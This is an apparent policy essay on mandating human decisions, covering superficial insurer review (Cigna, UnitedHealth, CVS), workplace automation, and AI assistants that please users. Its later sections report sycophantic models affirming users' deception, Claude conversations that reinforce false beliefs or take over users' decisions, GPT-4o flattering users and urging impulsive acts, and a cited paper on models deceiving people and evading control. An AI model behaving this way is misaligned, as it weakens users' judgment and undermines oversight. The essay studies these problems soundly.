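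A defender of mercy can reply that someone with no right to mercy can still have a right to a judge who is able to show it, just as a raffle ticket gives its buyer a right to be in the draw but not to the prize. The reply is persuasive for criminal courts, where leniency is part of the judge's job, but less so for housing benefit, where officials usually have no power to waive the rules.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for both an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, and rules for the system as a whole. Complaints can also reveal faults that an audit misses, and Huq accepts that individual review may help diagnose a system.

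Calibration also involves choices that accuracy tests cannot settle. Huq notes that the common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups, so someone must choose which inequality to accept. People subject to the system have an interest in that choice, which is one reason Adam-Prassl, who shares Huq's doubts about the right to a human decision, wants them to have influence before and above the point of decision. Technology has also weakened one argument on the other side. Huq wrote about tools that predict from a fixed set of inputs, but software like Nevada's reads transcripts and can take in an explanation its designers did not foresee.

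### Two tests: reading scans and predicting reoffending

Suppose a model reads scans better than doctors do. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have cancer, and the model misses 10 of them while doctors miss 20. A law that replaced the model's reading with a doctor's would send 10 more people home with an undetected tumour. The market-failure argument does not justify such a law. Patients cannot judge the quality of a reading, so the market may well supply too little testing of the model on the hospital's own patients, but a duty to test would address that directly.

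The rights argument barely applies to reading the scan either. Whether a scan shows a tumour is a question of fact, and answering it does not involve judging the patient. Choosing a treatment, however, depends on what the patient fears and hopes for. Susienka holds that a model may recommend a treatment but a doctor must take responsibility for applying it to the individual patient. This would allow the model to read the scan and the doctor to discuss what to do about it.

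A model might predict reoffending better than judges do. Huq cites a 2016 study of domestic violence cases which estimated that machine-led decisions could cut the share of repeat offenders among those released from 20% to 10%, although other researchers dispute that anyone can predict individual violence. The first three premises of the market-failure argument hold almost completely in this setting, because the court chooses the software and the defendant can neither inspect it nor take the case to another court. But the argument supports whatever reduces bad decisions, which could mean giving judges less discretion if the model is better.

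The rights argument is much stronger here than it was for scans. If the model estimates a defendant's risk at 30%, somebody must still decide whether that risk justifies jailing a person who has not been convicted. More data about reoffending cannot settle that question. Huq himself says that machines should not make morally charged judgments, yet he considers them suited to predictive judgments in bail and sentencing. These positions are consistent only if a person has set the risk threshold or decides what to do with the prediction.

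So the rights argument gives little reason to prefer a person's worse estimate of the facts, but it can justify letting a less accurate human judge what to do to someone. Even then, the argument has limits. A defendant whom a judge wrongly jails, and whom the model would have released, has suffered a serious wrong, and it is hard to believe that keeping the decision human justifies an unlimited number of such cases. People sometimes accept a loss of accuracy to keep a decision in human hands. In 2018, after pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and returned to human choices, which found far fewer. That choice may have been wrong, because a missed pipe harms the household it serves regardless of what the majority wanted.

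Patients who bear the risk themselves could waive a right to a human decision. A defendant's waiver is more complicated, because wrongly releasing the defendant can also harm a future victim.

### What makes a sector critical

A sector is critical when many of its decisions score highly on four criteria:

- **Severity:** the person can lose liberty, health, a home or the income they live on.
- **Irreversibility:** a later correction cannot undo the harm. An appeal can refund $350, but it cannot give back months in jail.
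- **No exit:** the person cannot refuse the decision or take their case to another decision-maker.
- **Dependence:** many people rely on one system, so that a single fault repeats itself across all of them.

Lack of exit strengthens the market-failure argument, because firms then do not face the pressure that made Klarna change course. Severity matters most to the rights argument, since few people would claim a right to a human decision about a late parcel. Irreversibility makes it risky to rely on lawsuits, which come after the harm. With dependence, a person whom one firm treats badly cannot count on being treated better by another.

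In Baum and Laux's terms, irreversibility also calls for a synchronous human role and dependence for an anticipatory one. Van Terheyden's bill was small and Cigna eventually paid it, so his claim was hardly critical. The PxDx list was a stronger candidate for regulation, because it affected hundreds of thousands of claims from people who mostly could not leave Cigna. The label "critical" fits particular decisions better than whole industries, since a health insurer handles both minor bills and life-saving treatment.

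Errors also do more harm in a critical sector, including those introduced by a human whose involvement the law requires. The four criteria strengthen the case for some kind of legal duty, and they make it more important that the duty leads to good decisions.

### Who is asking for a mandate

Unions have had the clearest recent success. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory on 30 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills it had sponsored. One, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, had used the language of rights, asking Newsom to protect "the dignity of work". Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) also cites workers who lost their jobs by mistake. Workers are a good example of people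 subject to software that somebody else bought. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

The same package of laws protects reviewers. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that doctors and other licensed providers will be able to use their own professional judgment when AI tools play a part in patient care.

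Consumer groups rely more on the market-failure argument, especially the difficulty of seeing how firms make decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in commenting on Colorado's new law on automated decisions. The law gives consumers a right to request meaningful human review after an adverse outcome, according to the Colorado General Assembly. In July, EPIC (2026) warned of risks hidden behind the corporate "black box" and asked the state to close loopholes. In October, EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The US Chamber of Commerce complains that the same draft rules require too much.

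Some AI researchers instead want human oversight for safety. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that pursue set objectives, systems that adapt to changes around them, and systems that develop their own objectives. It opposes the last kind without responsible human oversight, citing evidence that models have deceived people and evaded control, and it rejects any expiry date for this restriction. This position overlaps only slightly with the unions' and EPIC's. For example, PxDx has no objectives of its own, so a ban on full autonomy would not require doctors to open any files.

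## Whether cost pressure makes human review superficial

The premise of the market-failure argument is that a deployer saves the whole cost of a proper review but bears only part of the harm from a bad one. Simple arithmetic shows how wide that gap can be, and company records, court filings and a Senate inquiry give some idea of how firms respond to it.

### A worked example

A hypothetical insurer's software flags 200,000 claims a year for denial, and the insurer pays reviewers $60 an hour. Reviewing the claims costs $1.2 million a year if reviewers spend six minutes on each, and about $67,000 if they spend 20 seconds. If 10,000 of the flagged claims should be paid, and six-minute reviews catch all of these errors while 20-second reviews catch none, the longer reviews cost an extra $1.13 million, or about $113 per error caught.

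A missed error costs the insurer money only if the patient objects. If 1% of wrongly denied patients appeal, and each appeal costs the insurer $1,000 to handle, a missed error costs it $10 on average. The insurer therefore has no commercial reason to spend $113 to avoid that loss.

More generally, let *c* be the extra cost of careful review per error caught, *A* the cost of an appeal, and *p* the share of wrongly denied patients who appeal. Careful review pays for itself only if

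*p* × *A* > *c*, which means *p* > *c* / *A*.

Here *c* / *A* is 113 / 1,000, so more than about 11% of wrongly denied patients would have to appeal.

Even that figure is too kind to careful review, because it ignores the claim itself. When a reviewer catches an error, the insurer has to pay the claim. When the reviewer misses it, the insurer keeps the money unless the patient appeals and wins. If the claim is worth *V* and every appeal succeeds, a caught error costs the insurer *c* + *V* and a missed one costs *p* × (*A* + *V*). Careful review now pays only if

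*p* > (*c* + *V*) / (*A* + *V*).

For a $350 claim like van Terheyden's, the appeal rate would have to exceed 34%. For a $16,000 stay in a nursing facility, it would have to exceed 95%. (Where an employer funds the health plan and the insurer only administers it, the employer keeps the money, and the insurer gains only a satisfied client.)

Better software further weakens the commercial case for careful review. If the flagged claims contained 5,000 errors instead of 10,000, each one caught would cost twice as much, and the simple threshold would rise from 11% to about 23%. Lawsuits, fines and bad publicity strengthen the case, but for the $350 claim with 1% of patients appealing, they would have to add about $450 to the expected cost of each wrongful denial before careful review paid for itself.

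### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna's doctors were far quicker than the hurried reviewers in the example. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes each, which would keep nearly 90 doctors busy full-time for two months. Three medical directors made about 264,000 PxDx denials in two months, according to an internal spreadsheet that ProPublica saw. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

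Cost was the reason for the program's design. Alan Muney, whose team built it, said Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. Former executives put the cost of an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, at a few hundred dollars. Cigna expected to save about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $135 per denial, by adding a nerve test to the list in 2014. Ordinary review would have cost more than those denials saved. Cigna went ahead even though it had predicted "a negative customer experience" in a company presentation.

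So Cigna's real alternative to a quick signature was often to pay the claim without looking at it. A rule that made every denial expensive might lead an insurer to pay more small claims without its doctors reading any more files. Patients would mostly welcome that. Muney answers that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care and costs fall. This is a fair argument for refusing useless tests, but it doesn't justify refusing useful ones.

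In its answer to the policyholders' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. The plaintiffs accuse Cigna's doctors of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025).

The plaintiffs' case against Cigna has shrunk. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge rejected some claims as too late and found that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that another plaintiff left in August 2026, so two remain. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* set 29 October for the plaintiffs' class certification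 brief. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Unlike PxDx, UnitedHealth's nH Predict makes statistical predictions. It compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. naviHealth manages nursing and rehabilitation stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth let the tool's estimates replace doctors' decisions.

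UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies this. By its account, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve a stay but cannot deny one. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians who also receive eight to twelve weeks of training. Only the directors issue denials, applying Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

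The memorandum does describe a less direct influence. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although UnitedHealth says the coordinators' clinical judgment determines the schedule. In one case that reached the Senate, naviHealth's software projected a stay of 16.6 days, and the patient's attorney says naviHealth refused further cover on day 17. This timing is consistent with the software making the decision, but also with the software only prompting a review that day, in which a doctor read the file carefully.

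The one narrow question the court has allowed to go forward is whether UnitedHealth broke, as the plaintiffs allege, a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the magistrate judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's goals, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, how it evaluates and pays the relevant staff, and its internal AI Review Board's assessment of the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

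The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth want to recover the "price premium" they paid for their plans, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), and UnitedHealth has been trying to add a defence against this theory of damages. If the theory succeeds, an insurer that skimps on a promised review could owe money to patients who never appealed, which would give insurers more reason to review carefully. The worked example does not include this cost.

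### What the Senate inquiry found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together insure nearly 60% of people in Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6% over the same period, while its overall refusal rate hardly changed.

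UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of the process during those years. In 2021 a company committee heard that tests of one model had brought "faster handle times" and more denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that reviewers had missed the first time. If so, the software made review both quicker and more thorough. The Senate staff accept that clinicians still issued the denials in those tests. A rise in denials alongside automation also doesn't show that automation caused the rise.

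In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases that patients were likely to appeal. Its stated aim was "making the correct decision early in the process". An insurer that can predict how likely each patient is to appeal could also review the likely appeals carefully and skim the rest. The emails about the discussion don't show that anyone used predictions this way.

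By CVS's figures, reviewers' wages are small compared with the cost of care. In 2022 CVS estimated that 225,000 refusals of inpatient stays had saved $2.5 billion, about $11,000 each. Automating up to 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in staff time, about $76 each. An insurer therefore has little reason to hurry its doctors, and would willingly pay for an hour's work that led to one more refusal. When care is expensive, the danger is more that reviews will be biased toward refusal than that they will be superficial.

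Humana is a good example of cost pressure biasing reviewers without rushing them. It gave its reviewers training sessions that stressed the high cost of long-term acute care hospitals and urged them to ask "surprise questions" of the doctors requesting a place. Its refusal rate for those hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The Senate staff could not establish how far Humana used automation to refuse requests, but the rise can be explained without it.

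Reviewers can face pressure without anyone giving them an order. In one exchange at CVS, a manager linked the success of a plan to send doctors fewer "unnecessary" cases to how often the doctors refused the requests they did receive. Under that measure, approving a request makes the referral look unnecessary. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that productivity targets and scarce time make it rational for staff to go along with the machine. Spatola writes about public agencies, but the description also fits Cigna's monthly speed scorecards well.

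### Appeals against 19 insurers

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report from the US health department's inspector general, allows a rough check on the worked example. It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals.

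An appeal rate of 18% is well above the 11% at which careful review starts to save the insurer money in the simple version of the example, but far below the 95% needed once the insurer also counts the cost of the stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) puts that cost at $16,000 on average in traditional Medicare. The example's review and appeal costs are invented and won't match any real insurer's, but they hardly matter when the stay costs so much more.

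The 95% reversal rate among appeals doesn't show how many of all the refusals were mistakes, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Appeals directly reversed only about 17% of all refusals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, suggests that insurers may also reverse refusals to protect their plans' public star ratings, which fall if an insurer upholds a refusal and an independent reviewer then overturns it. The rating system penalises errors, but an insurer can avoid the penalty by reversing refusals for the few patients who appeal.

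naviHealth handled half of the nursing requests and refused 14% of them, more than insurers that did the work themselves (11%) or used other contractors (9%). On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of its refusals. These figures look damning for nH Predict, but they may have little to do with it. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's sample. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation facilities, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict at all. If UnitedHealth is right, naviHealth's staff refused the most care without the tool.

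### Amazon's warnings in Baltimore

Employers face different costs from insurers. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) retells a 2019 investigation by The Verge into an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. A lawyer for Amazon told the federal labour board in 2018 that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings or terminations "without input from supervisors". The system counted "time off task", the minutes a worker's scanner was idle. Amazon dismissed roughly 300 people for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, at a site with about 2,500 full-time staff.

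Amazon called it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people, and said that supervisors could override the process. In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisors were on the loop. The lawyer's letter and the company's reply could both be accurate if supervisors could step in but seldom did. Only a count of overrides would show how often they intervened.

The cost of supervisors' time can hardly explain their lack of input on dismissals. Three hundred dismissals in about 14 months is roughly five a week, so a manager could have spent an hour on each. The warnings that preceded them were presumably much more common, and supervisors who kept cancelling warnings would have undermined a system meant to keep up the pace of work. Wrongly dismissing a good worker does cost Amazon money, because it has to recruit and train a replacement, but that cost is small if replacements are easy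 to find.

In June 2021, after sustained criticism, Amazon began averaging idle time over a longer period. The change probably spared some workers a warning for one bad shift, but it did not change the supervisor's role.

### When firms pay for careful review

Firms do pay for human attention when their own money is at risk. Before PxDx, Cigna spent a few hundred dollars on a denial if the claim was large enough to justify it. According to UnitedHealthcare's meeting minutes, another tool, which points clinicians to relevant evidence, cut the time needed to review a request by six to ten minutes. Reviews must therefore have taken longer than that before, and longer than the careful reviewers in the worked example take. Klarna promised its customers access to people after its chief executive began to worry about poor service.

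CVS had a particularly clear reason to keep people involved. It tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that the model approved too many stays the company thought should be refused. CVS called these "Mistake" approvals, and they were ten times as common for post-acute care as for acute hospital admissions. An insurer loses thousands of dollars on a mistaken approval and usually nothing on a mistaken refusal. UnitedHealthcare also took money into account. Its automatic authorisation model approved some requests and set others aside for staff, based partly on how much the company would save by not paying for a human review.

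These examples support the claim that cost drives the depth of review, but they count against the claim that firms always skimp. Firms with the same incentive can also act differently. The 19 insurers in the inspector general's data all receive fixed payments per member, so each saves money when it refuses care, yet their refusal rates for nursing stays ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Differences between their patients may explain part of that range, but probably not all of it.

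The Cigna, UnitedHealth and Amazon cases can't be used to estimate how common superficial review is, because they are famous for what went wrong. Reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers don't investigate insurers whose doctors read every file, and the Senate staff looked at post-acute care because patients had complained about it. Two facts partly answer this concern. First, insurance executives told ProPublica that systems like PxDx had existed in various forms throughout the industry, and Muney said that his group had built one earlier at UnitedHealthcare. Second, PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care, notes that the 19 companies in the inspector general's sample cover 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment.

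### The missing data on review times and overrides

The inspector general's counts of refusals and appeals don't show how long anyone spent on a request. Public evidence on review times comes from scattered documents. Cigna's spreadsheet covers one program for two months in 2022, before California's SB 1120 restricted how insurers there use such software. UnitedHealthcare's minutes give the time saved per review but not the total. In a 2019 plan, CVS expected requests for approval of procedures to grow by 16% while its review team shrank from 242 people to 220. Each reviewer would have faced about 28% more requests unless software took over the difference, as CVS intended.

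Figures on overrides are even scarcer than figures on appeal reversals. An appeal reversal comes after a patient objects to the insurer's decision, while an override happens earlier, when a reviewer rejects the software's recommendation. None of the three insurers in the Senate inquiry regularly publishes a count of overrides. Wilson and colleagues propose surveying people who work with AI systems about how often they override them, and observing their daily work over a long period. Surveys would help, though people may recall overriding the software more often than logs would show.

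A proper test would record the software's output, the reviewer's decision, and the time the reviewer spent on each claim. An independent doctor would then judge a random sample of the same claims afresh, including denials that nobody appealed. Without that sample, no one can replace the worked example's 10,000 wrongful denials with a real number, which is needed to calculate the cost of catching each error.

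Official plans to collect more data do not, as described, cover minutes per case or what the software recommended. KFF reports that the federal Medicare agency began a pilot in 2026 to collect detailed figures by plan and type of service and expects to require them from 2027, but that the data will take several more years to appear. The figures should help show whether the several insurers that pledged in 2025 to improve prior authorisation have done so. The inspector general has asked for records of individual requests, including which contractor handled them.

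The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* describes a letter in which the two senators asked the three large insurers how many people evaluate post-acute requests, how many of those people are doctors, and how many requests they process, with answers due by 28 July 2026. Dividing the reviewers' total working hours by the number of requests would give a rough upper limit on the average time per case. The senators did not ask for a count of overrides. The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth may produce better records if the parties don't settle first.

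## Whether AI assistants built to please users weaken their own judgment

Developers need people to like their assistants, and people may like an assistant that agrees with them or decides for them, even if they slowly get worse at deciding for themselves. This pressure differs from the cost pressure on an insurer, which affects patients through a hurried or biased reviewer. When a person asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, there is no reviewer, and the developer saves no money by giving a bad answer.

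### How approval could turn into deference

People's approval can affect both how developers train an AI assistant and which version they release. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then adjust it to make its answers more useful. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict which one they will like. Further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the preference model scores highly. Developers can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in the finished product. Before releasing a new version, they often test it on a small share of users to see whether those users like it and keep using it.

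Building an AI assistant to please users tends to reward it for agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or lawbreaking. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic (overly agreeable) model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. They still rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again.

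Users may also check an assistant's answers less carefully after a few good ones, which increases its influence on what they do, even if it can only talk. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this process formally. It concludes that the harm a single answer can do changes as people use the product, so a check before launch that this harm is small may not stay accurate.

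An AI assistant built to please users could weaken their judgment even if nobody at the company wants them to become dependent. But users might rate honest advice highly, developers can give other goals more weight than approval, and people may keep checking what the assistant tells them.

### Disempowerment patterns in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for these patterns in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

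A small Claude model first filtered out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
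| Value judgment distortion | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user hands Claude decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one pattern, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. Rates were also higher among users who were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

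Signs that users had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. These were about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and one in fifty of those with moderate or severe potential for action distortion. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and later returned to write things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

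Claude rarely pushed these users toward a conclusion. They asked "What should I do?" or "Am I wrong?" and mostly accepted the answer. When Claude distorted someone's view of reality, it usually endorsed what the person already believed and seldom made something up.

The researchers then checked whether users liked such conversations, using more than 500,000 others that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three patterns had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that left the question for them to decide. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may only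 be because users complained less about basic failures as models improved, so personal conversations made up more of the sample.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model would turn this approval into training pressure. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, kept the 360 most likely to get one, and collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then picked the answer that the preference model scored highest from progressively larger sets of these answers. Choosing from more answers imitates stronger training, so the share of disempowering picks would have risen if the preference model favoured them. It hardly changed. This counts against the simplest version of the suspected mechanism. Users' raw ratings favoured disempowering conversations, but a preference model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless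 neither encouraged nor discouraged them. However, the test used invented prompts and a noisy grader, and other developers may train their preference models differently.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the count without the transcripts. Still, a company seeking good publicity would be unlikely to report that its users prefer potentially disempowering conversations. Two of the four researchers work outside Anthropic, the team published its rating instructions for others to use, and the International Conference on Machine Learning included *Who's in Charge?* in its 2026 programme. A more serious weakness is that Claude models rated the conversations with Claude. More than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement.

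It is also hard to tell from these rates how many people are affected. If severe reality distortion potential occurred at random, about a third of people who have ten conversations a week (520 a year) would encounter it within a year. It probably clusters among a small number of people who keep returning to the same subject, so the real share is likely much lower, but a study of single conversations cannot estimate it.

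### HumanAgencyBench scores by developer

HumanAgencyBench, by Sturgeon and colleagues, covers six behaviours, with 500 simulated user messages for each. GPT-4.1 wrote and screened the messages. Another OpenAI model, o3, started each reply at ten points and deducted points for faults. For example, if a student asks for help with a statistics problem but asks not to be told the answer, a reply that gives the full solution loses seven points. The result for each behaviour is the average score, expressed as a percentage.

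| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average of 25 models | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% | 62–81% for four of the newest models |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting a user's unusual values, such as caring more about palindromes than money | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, xAI 52.0%, Anthropic 25.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% | xAI 50.6% |
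| Defer important decisions | Handing a life decision back to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, Google 42.5%, Meta 30.3%, OpenAI 26.1%, xAI 17.8% |
| Encourage learning | Helping without giving the answer away | 33.5% | Claude-4.1-Opus 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become a user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 models 89–94%, Claude 4 models 12–24% |

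Anthropic's models supported human agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. xAI's did worst at deferring decisions and maintaining social boundaries, the two behaviours that most require resisting the user. When users asked for a major decision, the typical model expressed hesitation but still recommended something.

Only some scores fell from one generation of models to the next, though they should have fallen consistently if seeking users' approval were steadily pushing assistants to decide for people. Claude's score on social boundaries dropped sharply, which fits that explanation, but newer models from several developers ask far more clarifying questions than older ones did. On deferring decisions, OpenAI's models ranged from 2.1% to 48.8%. Differences this large suggest that a developer's choices about each model matter more than any general trend. Because models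 vary so much and the results stop at 2025 models such as GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude-4.1-Opus, the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

People disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, the typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model o3 agreed with their average rating moderately well, at 0.58. Each test is also a single message, so the benchmark cannot detect a user who checks less and less over several months.

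### Experiments on manipulative design

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence that a product's design can change people's choices. Most concern "dark patterns", interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered participants an identity-theft protection plan that they believed would cost them money. Acceptance was 11% with a neutral screen, 26% with mild dark patterns and 42% with aggressive ones, according to Strahilevitz's slides for the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022). Counting people who quit the experiment as refusals lowers the last figure to 37%, which implies that roughly one in eight people shown the aggressive version quit.

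An interface can steer people away from a choice even when they know what they want. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later experiment in which more than 1,700 people signed up for a fake video-streaming service and made six privacy choices. The researchers told half of them to protect their privacy as much as possible. Repeated prompts, extra clicks and changed defaults still led many of these people to give up more data than they would have otherwise. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) used a browser extension to vary real cookie banners and found that hiding options behind an extra click had the largest effect, while purely visual tricks had smaller ones.

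These experiments show that design can greatly change what people choose, but not that it weakens their judgment. A dark pattern can succeed once without making the user worse at the next decision. It also works against what the user wants, so some people notice and leave. People enjoy an agreeable assistant, and few will leave a product for making them feel understood, so customer pressure is even less likely to correct agreeableness than dark patterns.

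### OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly agreeable model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

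Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches over such problems, even when user trials look good.

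OpenAI reversed the flattering ChatGPT update within days, though no law on consequential decisions forced it to. Such laws, including Colorado's, mostly cover decisions that an organisation makes about somebody else, whereas a person who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job is making their own decision. The reversal is good evidence for self-regulation because it came much faster than a regulator could have acted. But the flattery was crude enough for people to notice, and an assistant that gave a firm and plausible answer to every personal question would probably not cause the same alarm.

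Some of the trouble also predated the April update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Withdrawing the update could not have removed the cause of those conversations.

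Commercial pressure returned in October 2025, when Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to the same investigation, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Turley told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The Decoder attributes this pressure to the growth OpenAI needs to support a valuation of about $500 billion. The goal gave staff a reason to make ChatGPT more flattering again, though it does not prove that OpenAI did so.

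### When delegating is the user's own choice

Even a strong drift towards AI assistants deciding for people might be harmless if those people would want it on reflection. People often hand decisions to others, as when one partner in a couple manages the savings or a patient asks the surgeon to choose between two operations. Deciding whom to rely on takes judgment too, and delegating leaves more time for the choices a person cares about most.

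Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They do not count deference, or the loss of many skills, as disempowering in itself. A traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars can still use GPS to go where they want. They also acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

On HumanAgencyBench, an assistant loses points for making a decision that the user has explicitly asked it to make, even if the user explains that they are under stress. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that some people, such as experienced users who want a best guess immediately without first answering a question, may prefer low-scoring assistants. An assistant that always hands the decision back overrides such users' wishes to protect their agency.

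But someone who delegates freely must also be able to notice when the arrangement is going badly, and to end it. Flattery can damage that ability. The users who adopted false beliefs and kept giving Claude a thumbs-up were talking to it voluntarily. Their approval is weak evidence that the conversations were good for them, because their false beliefs shaped it.

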